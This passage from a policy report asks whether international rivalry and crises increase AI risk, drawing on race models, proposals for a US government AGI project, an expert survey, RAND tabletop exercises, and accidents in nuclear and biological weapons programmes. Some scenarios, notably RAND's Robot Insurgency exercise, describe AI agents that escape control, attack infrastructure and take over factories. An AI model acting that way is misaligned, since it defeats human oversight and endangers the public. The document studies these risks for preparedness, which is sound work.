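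The Cold War also supplies a counterexample. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Each superpower was safer if the other's weapons were secure. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same applies to AI, because no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. They want governments to share methods for making AI safe even if they agree on nothing else.

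However, the comparison with warhead locks may be too favourable. Better methods for making AI systems follow instructions may also make them better weapons, whereas a better lock does not make a warhead more powerful, so governments would have a reason to keep these methods secret. Sharing also does not give developers more time, and a developer in a hurry may not use a safety method that a rival has given away. Rivalry is therefore likely to weaken safety work that takes time or reveals capabilities, but it may do little harm to research that people can publish without helping a competitor.

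### A government crash programme

A government that believed it was in a race might take over AI development itself. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which the US Congress set up in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, proposed something close to this in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud-computing and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a high priority rating. Neither measure concerns safety. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but a journalist's reply, The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called the evidence for such a race "threadbare".

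Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a fuller case for a government project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will take charge of the leading AI companies by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts and a more or less voluntary merger rather than outright nationalisation.

Much of the case is about theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, has a complete copy of it. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies probably cannot keep out a determined Chinese intelligence effort. A government could vet and monitor staff, move them to secure sites and guard the data centres. Without such protection, American companies' caution would achieve little, because other states could run stolen copies without any precautions.

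A merger would also reduce the number of racers. While several American companies compete, each risks falling behind if it pauses alone. A single project with a clear lead over China could use part of that lead for safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months to investigate a warning sign. The race models support part of this argument, because in them fewer teams usually mean less danger if enmity stays the same.

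Aschenbrenner doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up when the situation changes every week. He also thinks it would be reckless to let company executives command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. Elected governments at least have courts, laws and generals who can refuse illegal orders.

Katzke and Futerman reply by accepting two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the project before completion.

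They consider three ways the United States might avoid this danger and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its project, but it would have to conceal enormous data centres and their electricity use. China might hold back because it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

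Espionage creates a similar problem. The United States will not keep its lead if China can steal the project's work, but China has more reason to attack if security prevents the theft. Tight security may also discourage talented researchers from joining, and a project concentrated in a few places is easier to destroy.

A country that won the race would still be in danger. To overwhelm other great powers, an AI system would have to improve faster than they could respond, and methods for controlling it might not improve as quickly. If the methods did work, a small number of people would control a system stronger than the rest of their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier, so an American victory might destroy the democracy the project was supposed to defend.

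This is a powerful objection to a plan that requires a long lead, a well-informed rival and continued peace. It has less force if AI gives its developers only a gradual military advantage, because other states could then keep up, which would weaken the reasons to race and to attack. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about preventive attacks are also relevant, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will not start a war to prevent it, though they will also take little care in building it.

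Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. American leaders think they have a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, building it seems less dangerous than waiting. But if they put the chance of a Chinese project at only 5%, they would do better to wait. A crisis that raised their suspicion from 5% to 20% could therefore reverse the decision. Katzke and Futerman think inspections and satellite images could keep suspicion low, because such a project would need very large data centres. They acknowledge that this would be harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing power.

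Later critics question whether a government would use its lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it is pursuing "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human goals. After a merger, one government would decide whether to slow down, whatever its priorities were. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that the essay gives too little thought to a pause. It also argues that Aschenbrenner underestimates both the prospects for international cooperation and the risk that AGI would lead to nuclear war.

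Aschenbrenner also doubts that a government project would be competent, and he expects officials to act late and clumsily. He wants the government to step in a couple of years before AI begins to improve itself rapidly, because a last-minute takeover would be far more chaotic. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) gives a practical reason to step in early. Nobody can add good security at the end, since essential infrastructure takes years to build and engineers cannot redesign chips overnight. It also calls for something like the chain of command for nuclear weapons, to prevent any person or small group from using the technology unchecked. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a project under direct US government control.

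Such preparations make a state-run project more defensible, but a crisis makes them less likely. Aschenbrenner expects a government project to begin after a frightening demonstration of what AI can do or the discovery of Chinese spies in American AI companies. An alarmed government would want results quickly and have little patience for new oversight. The best argument for a state-run project applies when officials plan it in advance, but wartime urgency would tend to make them improvise.

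Washington may also react less strongly than Aschenbrenner predicted. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares his essay's forecasts with later events and finds that commercial deals and looser export controls do not fit the security response he expected. It finds his forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions.

### How tension could help

Clare left tension out of the model partly because it could also make the world safer. States that expect an attack are more likely to develop defences, and some of these also protect against accidents. Secure computer networks, for example, could stop both foreign hackers and an AI system that had escaped human control. If tension prevented more harm from accidents than it caused through attacks, the world would be safer overall.

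However, some defences frighten other states. A perfect missile shield would let its owner attack without fear of nuclear retaliation, so a rival might strike before the shield was ready. Rendall and colleagues list such a shield among analysts' fears about superintelligence. They also say that nobody yet knows whether or how developers can steer AI towards helping defenders more than attackers. Tension is therefore most likely to help when it leads to defences that threaten nobody, such as more secure software. Governments can also pay for these in calm times, though they may be less willing.

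A divided world might also avoid making the same mistake everywhere. Clare suggests that the Covid-19 pandemic could have been even worse if every country had adopted policies like those of the United States. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any policy for controlling AI has a 10% chance of failing. If five states adopt the same policy, there is a 10% chance that it fails in all of them. If they adopt five policies that fail independently, the chance that all five fail drops to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one fails rises from 10% to 41%.

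The relevant figure depends on how far the harm spreads. If a bad policy mainly hurts the country that adopts it, other countries can learn from the mistake, and variety is valuable. If one developer could lose control of a system that then spread around the world, the 41% applies. Rendall and colleagues call this problem the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer can determine the outcome for everyone. Variety therefore protects more against local failures, such as a badly designed rule for AI in hospitals, than against the worst AI catastrophes.

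Variety can help with those too. More independent attempts make it more likely that one state discovers how to make advanced AI safe, and that state could then share the method. But other states would have to hear about it, believe that it works and trust that it is not a trick, and fragmentation makes all of this harder. States can also choose different policies without being hostile. Allies with different rules could still warn one another when a system failed, while rivals might hide the failure.

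## Expert surveys and tabletop exercises

The causal arguments about war and government projects rest on the judgement of a few writers. Researchers have consulted more people by asking specialists how likely various harms are, and by running exercises in which officials and analysts decide how to respond to imaginary AI crises.

### A survey of AI experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions over several rounds without meeting. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons given, without names, so that members can revise their answers in the next. Because the answers are anonymous, it is harder for members to defer to the most eminent people on the panel.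 Members who misread a question can also correct themselves in a later round, so any disagreement that remains is more likely to be genuine.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. The risk most relevant to this question is "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to build and use AI and become more likely to release unsafe systems. Of the 272 experts, 68 claimed expertise in it.

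For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new precautions against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table shows the four risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

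| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The 16.6% figure is less alarming than it looks because the bar for "catastrophic" was fairly low. Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion would qualify. This equates one death with a loss of only $100,000, so the financial threshold is much easier to reach. One panel member complained that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, it would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole were flourishing.

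Earlier forecasting tournaments, including one that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The different thresholds explain part of the gap. The choice of participants may explain some of the rest, since specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

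A panel that is too pessimistic about everything could still rank the risks correctly. But different specialists rated different risks, and they may worry most about their own field, which could distort the ranking. When all 272 experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often. That may be because competitive dynamics is a cause of harm, and people asked what they fear tend to name the harm itself, such as a cyberattack.

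The experts' written comments show the same difficulty. One expert revised their scores after reading other people's reasons and concluding that competition could lead to "quite severe harm scenarios" through corner-cutting, pressure to release systems early, and unwise attempts to have AI improve itself. The expert added that competition might worsen tensions between states, or the reverse. Another expert saw governance failure as an earlier cause and gave it a 40% chance of catastrophic harm, reasoning that weak oversight leads to racing and unsafe releases. The panel's average was about 14%.

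Racing and weak governance are risk factors, so experts could count the same disaster under several headings. One example is an attack with a weapon that an AI system released in a rush helped to design. Even so, many of the specialists surveyed see racing as a route to serious harm within five years, which gives some support to the race models' central assumption.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

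A more useful forecast would give two probabilities of an AI catastrophe, one if the great powers go to war and one if they stay at peace. Clare's ranges for the use of new weapons are conditional in this way, but they are one researcher's estimates. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about war or broken alliances. Their two scenarios also give conditional forecasts, but these show how much the experts think ordinary precautions would help.

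The experts estimated that precautions would cut the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by about 10 percentage points, as much as for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues point out that a high risk has further to fall, but that cannot fully explain this result, because competitive dynamics started about 5 points lower than dangerous capabilities. The experts seem to have thought racing was easier to reduce than most of the other severe risks.

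If so, a crisis could do harm just by preventing those precautions. Suppose, with invented odds, that governments and companies have a 60% chance of adopting them in calm times but only a 30% chance during a war scare. On the panel's figures, the chance of catastrophic harm from racing would rise from about 11% to 14%. This calculation leaves out any increase in racing, so the full effect could be larger.

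However, the experts may have been thinking mainly of companies. One wrote that AI developers could make the race less intense fairly easily, for example by forming a jointly owned insurer to police one another. The same expert was less certain about the international level, where crisis stress would matter most. The survey described the precautions in a single sentence, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies from one another.

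Few of the people surveyed would have to make these decisions. Among the experts who named their type of employer, 12 worked in government and 9 for a leading AI company. AI specialists may not know how a cabinet behaves in an emergency, and tabletop exercises are an attempt to find out.

### Playing out a race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about an AI race. Teams represent either governments, including China's, or AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. All of them want to build "radically transformative AI". Over several turns, each team decides what to research and how to treat its rivals. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gained firmer rules in 2019. Its facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

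Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust. In another recurring outcome, some teams did strong safety work, but a state that had fallen behind then started a conflict that undid it. The basic race model cannot produce this outcome because a losing team in it can only take fewer precautions. Human players can think of moves that a model's designers left out. Katzke and Futerman had argued that a state might attack rather than let a rival reach superintelligence first, and players in that position sometimes chose to fight.

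Still, players can easily start a war in an exercise because nobody dies and the game ends the same day. A real leader who was losing an AI race would have to weigh nuclear retaliation, economic collapse and the chance that the rival's project would fail on its own. The games are therefore better evidence that a losing state would consider war than that it would start one.

The facilitators may also bias the results, because they explain the world to the players and help decide what follows from each move. A facilitator who expects races to end badly may unintentionally run games in which they do. The lessons also come largely from the three lead facilitators' recollections, although an independent party conducted structured interviews with them.

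RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, has run a larger series of exercises with a narrower purpose. Girven, a member of the team, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction. In a typical run, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council. They receive a briefing, discuss what the president should do, and then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

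*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a race scenario in which players learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already crossed the threshold and asks for government support.

Players in the six runs disagreed about what to do because they held different beliefs about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though this meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Others put safety first and would have given up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

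Race models usually give each state a single level of enmity. In this exercise, people with the same briefing and the same job disagreed about how bad it would be to lose. The response to a real crisis could therefore depend on which officials are advising the president, and a president who had dismissed the cautious ones would hear only one side. The exercise also shows a form of corner-cutting that the models leave out, in which players advising a government wanted to skip procedures that might have given officials a chance to object.

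Some of the proposals would have been hard to reverse. Players often favoured more investment and looser energy rules, and they considered giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Yet they had no quick way to check whether China's timetable was realistic or whether the American company had built AGI, and a company that wants public money has a reason to exaggerate.

The scenario presents the Chinese programme as an intelligence finding. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing at all, so in a real crisis a government's first mistake might be to believe such a finding. An exercise that begins with the race under way cannot show how often governments would make that mistake.

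### Playing out an emergency

A second RAND scenario more closely matches the fear that leaders under stress will misread an AI accident. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, beginning in spring 2025. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun taking over factories.

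In the first turn, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had escaped human control, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

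This is the most direct evidence from any of the exercises that existing tension could make an AI accident worse. A government that already expects a Chinese attack is more likely to suspect China first, and if it then mobilised its military, it would lose the partner it needed. When players did not know whether more attacks were coming, they also leaned towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures that would themselves be disruptive.

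The players found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But they doubted the government could do much of what they wanted. It had no reliable way to shut down only the dangerous machines, and most of the people who could analyse a hostile AI system worked for private companies. Some players wondered whether they could even trust their telephones. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

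Once players in all four runs knew that the enemy was an AI system, they said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. That supports the claim that a shared danger brings rivals together. But they also said that the United States should set up a private channel to Beijing on this subject beforehand, because diplomacy would be difficult to organise in time. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. The players soon wanted to cooperate but lacked a way to do it, and fragmentation would make that problem worse.

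The scenario made cooperation look easier than it might be, because the organisers told the players in the second turn that AI agents were responsible. A real government might receive conflicting reports for weeks, and its rival would have to believe the same explanation. The players were also not all people who would make such decisions. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former US officials, and one group had one official and eleven analysts. RAND has since run ten exercises, with 119 participants, on a different emergency, a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*).

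Serving policymakers had a larger role in three European exercises. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France to act as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

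The officials spent time arguing about whether they were in a national crisis because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They could not test FlowGPT independently and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting their own failure and damaging a company they had supported. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal to bring AI companies under government direction, since a government may find it harder to stop a project it has paid for. The second model made whatever influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer useless.

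International negotiations were too slow to help during the exercise. The officials also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. But they saw an opportunity, because the crisis brought attention, money and political will that could support lasting improvements. Their complaints are stronger evidence than their optimism. Officials who can't find a procedure in an exercise probably can't find it in an emergency either, but nobody in the exercise had to find the money in a real budget or defend the spending a year later.

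These weaknesses existed without a war or a broken alliance. The organisers told Robot Insurgency players to assume that world politics was much as it is today, so the players' decisions cannot show how much a more fragmented world would add to these weaknesses. The organisers could measure that by giving the same emergency to two groups of officials, one with a working channel to Beijing and one without. Smith and colleagues are considering a similar change for later runs, letting some players identify the attacker quickly.

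## Nuclear and biological weapons programmes built in haste

The people who built the first nuclear weapons, and later the Soviet Union's biological weapons, feared real enemies and handled real hazards, unlike players in a tabletop exercise, who know that nobody will die. Some of their decisions led to accidents that historians can now reconstruct. It is hard to judge what would have happened without the pressure, because dangerous work sometimes goes wrong in calm times too.

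### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, began in 1942 out of fear that Germany would build one first. A German chemist had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and several of the project's leading physicists had fled the Nazis. Because time was scarcer than money, the managers pursued nearly every promising route to a bomb at once, and finished two very different designs within three days of each other (Ord, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 2022).

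In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic bomb would produce heat without precedent on Earth, perhaps enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might spread until it consumed the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, took the problem to a superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any such risk.

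The physicists answered the question by comparing how fast hot air gains energy from nuclear fusion with how fast it loses energy as radiation. The reaction can spread only where the gain is larger. In a version of the argument written up in 1946, they deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts, and the losses were still larger than the gains.

Compton reportedly said in a later interview that the test would not have gone ahead if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. But *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. The physicists' analysis also left open a remote chance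 that the reaction would spread in some more complicated way.

Ord credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously and putting some of their best people on it. But wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking the work, and the scientists doing it badly wanted the bomb to be safe to test. Ord thinks the chance of a major error should have been below 1%, and doubts that it was. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing, even though they had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about the physics than the wartime scientists.

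A fuller analysis in 1979 confirmed that the atmosphere was never in danger, so peace would not have changed the outcome. In peacetime, though, outsiders would probably have scrutinised the calculation. Ord points out that even a secret project could have asked a second team to study the problem independently, or appointed people to argue against going ahead. Neither would have taken much time.

On July 16, 1945, the Manhattan Project tested a plutonium bomb on a 100-foot tower in the New Mexico desert. The fallout from the test, code-named Trinity, caused harm. *Project Trinity, 1945-1946* (Maag and Rohrer, 1982) reports that planners made July 16 the earliest date even though forecasters expected better weather on the 18th and 19th. President Truman needed the result for a conference with Allied leaders at Potsdam. However, on the night of the test, the test director waited an hour and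 a half for the weather to improve.

Two scientists had warned beforehand of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, agreed to radiation monitors and an evacuation plan to avoid legal problems, but cared most about secrecy. Between 144 and 160 soldiers stood by to move residents, but Oppenheimer had approved evacuation only at 60 to 100 roentgens (a measure of radiation exposure), at least 600 times the daily limit of 0.1. Nobody warned the residents, and the government told them an ammunition dump had exploded. The monitors had overlooked some people living nearby, including a family close to a canyon where radiation was high.

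Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, combined historical weather data with a computer model and found that Trinity's fallout reached 46 states within ten days. They caution that the amount of material on the ground is not a measure of health risk. For New Mexico, Cahoon, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Projected Cancer Risks to Residents of New Mexico from Exposure to Trinity*, estimated the extra cancers by 2034 among about 581,000 people alive at the time:

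| Cancer | Extra cases, 90% uncertainty range |
|---|---|
| Solid cancers, except thyroid and most skin cancers | 210 to 460 |
| Thyroid cancer | 80 to 530 |
| Leukaemia, except one common type | Up to 10 |

These are cases, not deaths, and Cahoon and colleagues expected about 183,000 solid cancers in the same population even without fallout. The harm was uneven. In the five worst-affected counties, one- and two-year-olds received an average thyroid dose of about 170 milligrays (a gray measures the radiation energy that tissue absorbs).

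A delay of two or three days would not have prevented the fallout, because a bomb exploded so close to the ground draws up soil and scatters it, though different winds might have carried the dust elsewhere. Secrecy probably did more avoidable harm than the deadline, because parents who knew about the fallout could have kept their children indoors and stopped giving them fresh milk, a major source of radioactive iodine.

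Wartime urgency is a poor explanation for the two best-known deaths at Los Alamos. Both followed criticality accidents, in which a piece of plutonium briefly sustains a chain reaction and gives off a burst of radiation. Harry Daghlian's accident happened on August 21, 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender. Louis Slotin was working by hand with the same plutonium core on May 21, 1946. The Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* describes how two hemispheres crashed together. Slotin knocked them apart and died nine days later. Working by hand was a wartime habit, but the laboratory had nine months of peace to change it and switched to remote controls only after the second accident.

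### Rivals who were not racing

By the time of the Trinity test, the original reason for the Manhattan Project, the fear of a German bomb, had gone. Germany had decided in 1942 against a full-scale bomb programme, partly because its experts expected a bomb to come too late to affect the war. The Allies learned this only towards the end of 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, then resigned, but no other scientist left for that reason. The work continued at full speed even after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

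Ord still thinks it was reasonable to race, given what the scientists knew. Germany had committed early and had enough industry, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States did on the bomb. Better information might not have made everyone safer. Some American scientists might have stopped if they had known in 1942 that Germany had given up, but Germany would very likely have expanded its programme if it had known how much the Americans were doing.

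Ignorance of Germany's plans also created new dangers. In 1943 several leading American scientists feared that Germany might use radioactive material to poison Allied food supplies, so they began theoretical work on doing the same to Germany. They dropped it once further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to do this.

The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. The air force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing about Soviet missile production. By then, fear of this "missile gap" had helped justify a rapid American build-up, which did not slow when the gap turned out to be imaginary.

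Intelligence can also underestimate a rival, as when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb sooner than American officials expected. The race models describe how people behave once they are in a close race, but they leave out how a war scare can convince people that they are in one, as in these cases. A project that begins because of a mistake then acquires a budget, a staff and new purposes, so correcting the mistake may not end it.

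### Mayak

The Soviet Union was behind the United States in developing nuclear weapons. After the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme under Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police. Talks on international control of atomic energy soon failed. The Soviet government built a plutonium complex, now called Mayak, in the southern Urals. Its first reactor started in June 1948 and produced the plutonium for the bomb that the Soviet Union tested on August 29, 1949.

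Production took priority over almost everything else. In early 1949 corrosion forced the reactor to shut down. The country had too little uranium to replace the fuel, so workers removed the radioactive fuel and sorted much of it by hand for reuse. In the worst years, average doses in parts of the complex were around one sievert a year, about fifty times today's usual limit for radiation workers. Doctors eventually diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in more than 1,500 employees.

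The plant also opened without enough storage for its waste. Between 1949 and 1956 it discharged about 76 million cubic metres of radioactive liquid into the Techa, a small river that supplied villages with drinking water. Most of the radioactivity entered the river in 1950 and 1951. The authorities moved about 7,500 villagers, some of them years later. Long-term studies of about 30,000 people who lived along the river attribute to radiation 2% to 3% of their deaths from solid cancers and around half of their cases of the leukaemias that radiation can cause. Early doses are uncertain because researchers had to reconstruct them decades later. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* records that data on the workers and villagers now contribute to international guidance on radiation.

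On September 29, 1957, a waste tank at Mayak exploded. Its cooling system had failed, the liquid had boiled away, and the remaining dry salts detonated with the force of roughly 70 to 100 tonnes of TNT. About nine-tenths of the released radioactivity fell near the tank. The rest drifted over an area where about 270,000 people lived, and the authorities moved about 10,000 of them over the next two years. Nobody has a reliable count of the cancers that followed. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989.

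The race to the first bomb explains much of the river dumping, because a slower programme could have built storage before it started making plutonium. But the United States had also hurried, and its plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State stored its most radioactive waste in underground tanks from the start. Hanford still contaminated the Columbia River, and many of its tanks later leaked, but it did not put waste of that kind into a village's drinking water. The difference is probably due in part to the Soviet government, which villagers could neither question nor vote out.

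Urgency explains less of the tank explosion, which came eight years after the first Soviet test. Managers had time in those years to repair or replace the cooling system, which was hard to inspect. They were still under pressure to produce, but secrecy and low standards might have led to the same accident in a slower programme.

### Windscale

Britain hurried to build a bomb after its ally, the United States, stopped sharing most of its nuclear secrets. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb before the end of the war without the British programme. But in August 1946 the US Atomic Energy Act ended almost all sharing of nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb.

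Engineers built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium. They cooled the reactors by blowing air past the fuel and out through tall chimneys, a design that was quicker to build than the water-cooled one at Hanford. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

The pressure then increased, because ministers wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international ban on testing could stop them, and they hoped that having one would persuade Washington to share secrets again. The programme needed more plutonium, as well as tritium, a form of hydrogen that the reactors were not designed to make. To get more plutonium, engineers trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cartridges, because the fins absorbed some of the neutrons. To get tritium, they loaded cartridges of a lithium-magnesium alloy that catches fire easily. Later versions held more of the alloy and had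 less protection around it.

The fire started during routine maintenance. Radiation causes energy to build up in graphite, the material around the fuel, and operators had to release it from time to time by carefully heating the reactor. On October 8, 1957, they thought the energy release was dying out and heated the reactor a second time, but their instruments were not in the hottest places. Two days later they found fuel burning. Carbon dioxide failed to put out the fire, so on October 11 they used water, despite the risk of an explosion, and shut off the air. Investigators have never settled whether a uranium or a lithium-magnesium cartridge burned first.

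The fire killed nobody at the time. The best-known later estimate is that it caused about 240 cancers, roughly 100 of them fatal, but this depends on uncertain figures for how much radioactive material escaped and how harmful small doses are. The toll would have been higher without the filters at the top of the chimneys. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding them after construction had begun, and colleagues had mocked them as a folly.

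The authorities also stopped sales of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. The highest thyroid dose that officials estimated from measurements of local children was about 160 milligrays, close to the average for toddlers in the five New Mexico counties worst affected by Trinity. The two figures come from different methods, and the events differed in size, but New Mexico had no milk ban or public warning.

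The government was less open about the causes. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full inquiry report secret, partly because he feared it would undermine American confidence in Britain just as he was trying to restore cooperation. It remained secret until 1988. In July 1958 the two countries signed an agreement that resumed nuclear sharing. The Soviet launch of Sputnik and Britain's own hydrogen bomb tests had both helped Macmillan's case.

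This is the clearest of the four cases in which a broken alliance led to haste. The best evidence is that once the alliance was working again, Britain could trade plutonium for American tritium, so it no longer had to make all its own tritium in unsuitable reactors. American engineers also had experience with graphite reactors that might have helped the British understand the stored energy sooner. If sharing had continued, Britain might still have wanted its own bomb and built reactors with some of the same faults, but it would have had much less reason to push them so hard in 1957.

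Britain wanted to become a useful partner again to the country that had shut it out, not to beat it. An ally excluded from a leading AI project might likewise rush to build its own because it could no longer rely on its partner or wanted something to bargain with.

### Sverdlovsk

The Soviet biological weapons programme expanded while relations with the United States were improving. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but had no system of inspections. Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat, and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later wrote that US intelligence had fed Moscow false hints of a continuing secret programme, which would have encouraged this belief.

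On April 2, 1979, a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died, and the true toll may be higher because the KGB confiscated hospital records. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated in the early 1990s and worked out where known victims had been that day. Most had been in a narrow strip extending about 4 kilometres downwind, and farm animals had died up to 50 kilometres away along the same line. The team estimated that the facility had released between a few milligrams and about a gram of spores.

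Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, gave the most detailed explanation of the leak. He said that workers removed a clogged filter and failed to record this properly, and that the next shift restarted the machinery without one. His account is second-hand. He also said the plant worked around the clock, so production pressure may have contributed.

Much of the harm came from the secrecy that followed the release. Anthrax victims in Sverdlovsk fell ill between a few days and about six weeks afterwards, and antibiotics usually prevent the disease if people take them before symptoms appear. A truthful warning on the first day could have saved many of them. Instead, local doctors had to work out the cause, and the government blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

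If Soviet leaders had been able to confirm that the American programme was over, they would have had less reason to produce anthrax in a large city. They might have done so anyway, since the programme had powerful supporters in the army and industry. Sverdlovsk is a case of fragmentation more than of wartime urgency, because there was no war or obvious deadline, and neither side could check the other's compliance with the treaty.

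### How far the pattern holds

Anyone who looks for pressure in four weapons programmes chosen for their serious accidents will find it, so finding it does not show how much pressure adds to the risk. Estimating that would require counting the hurried programmes that went well and the accidents in unhurried programmes. Ord suggests several cases for comparison, including wartime radar, the code-breaking at Bletchley Park and the space race, but nobody has made such a count.

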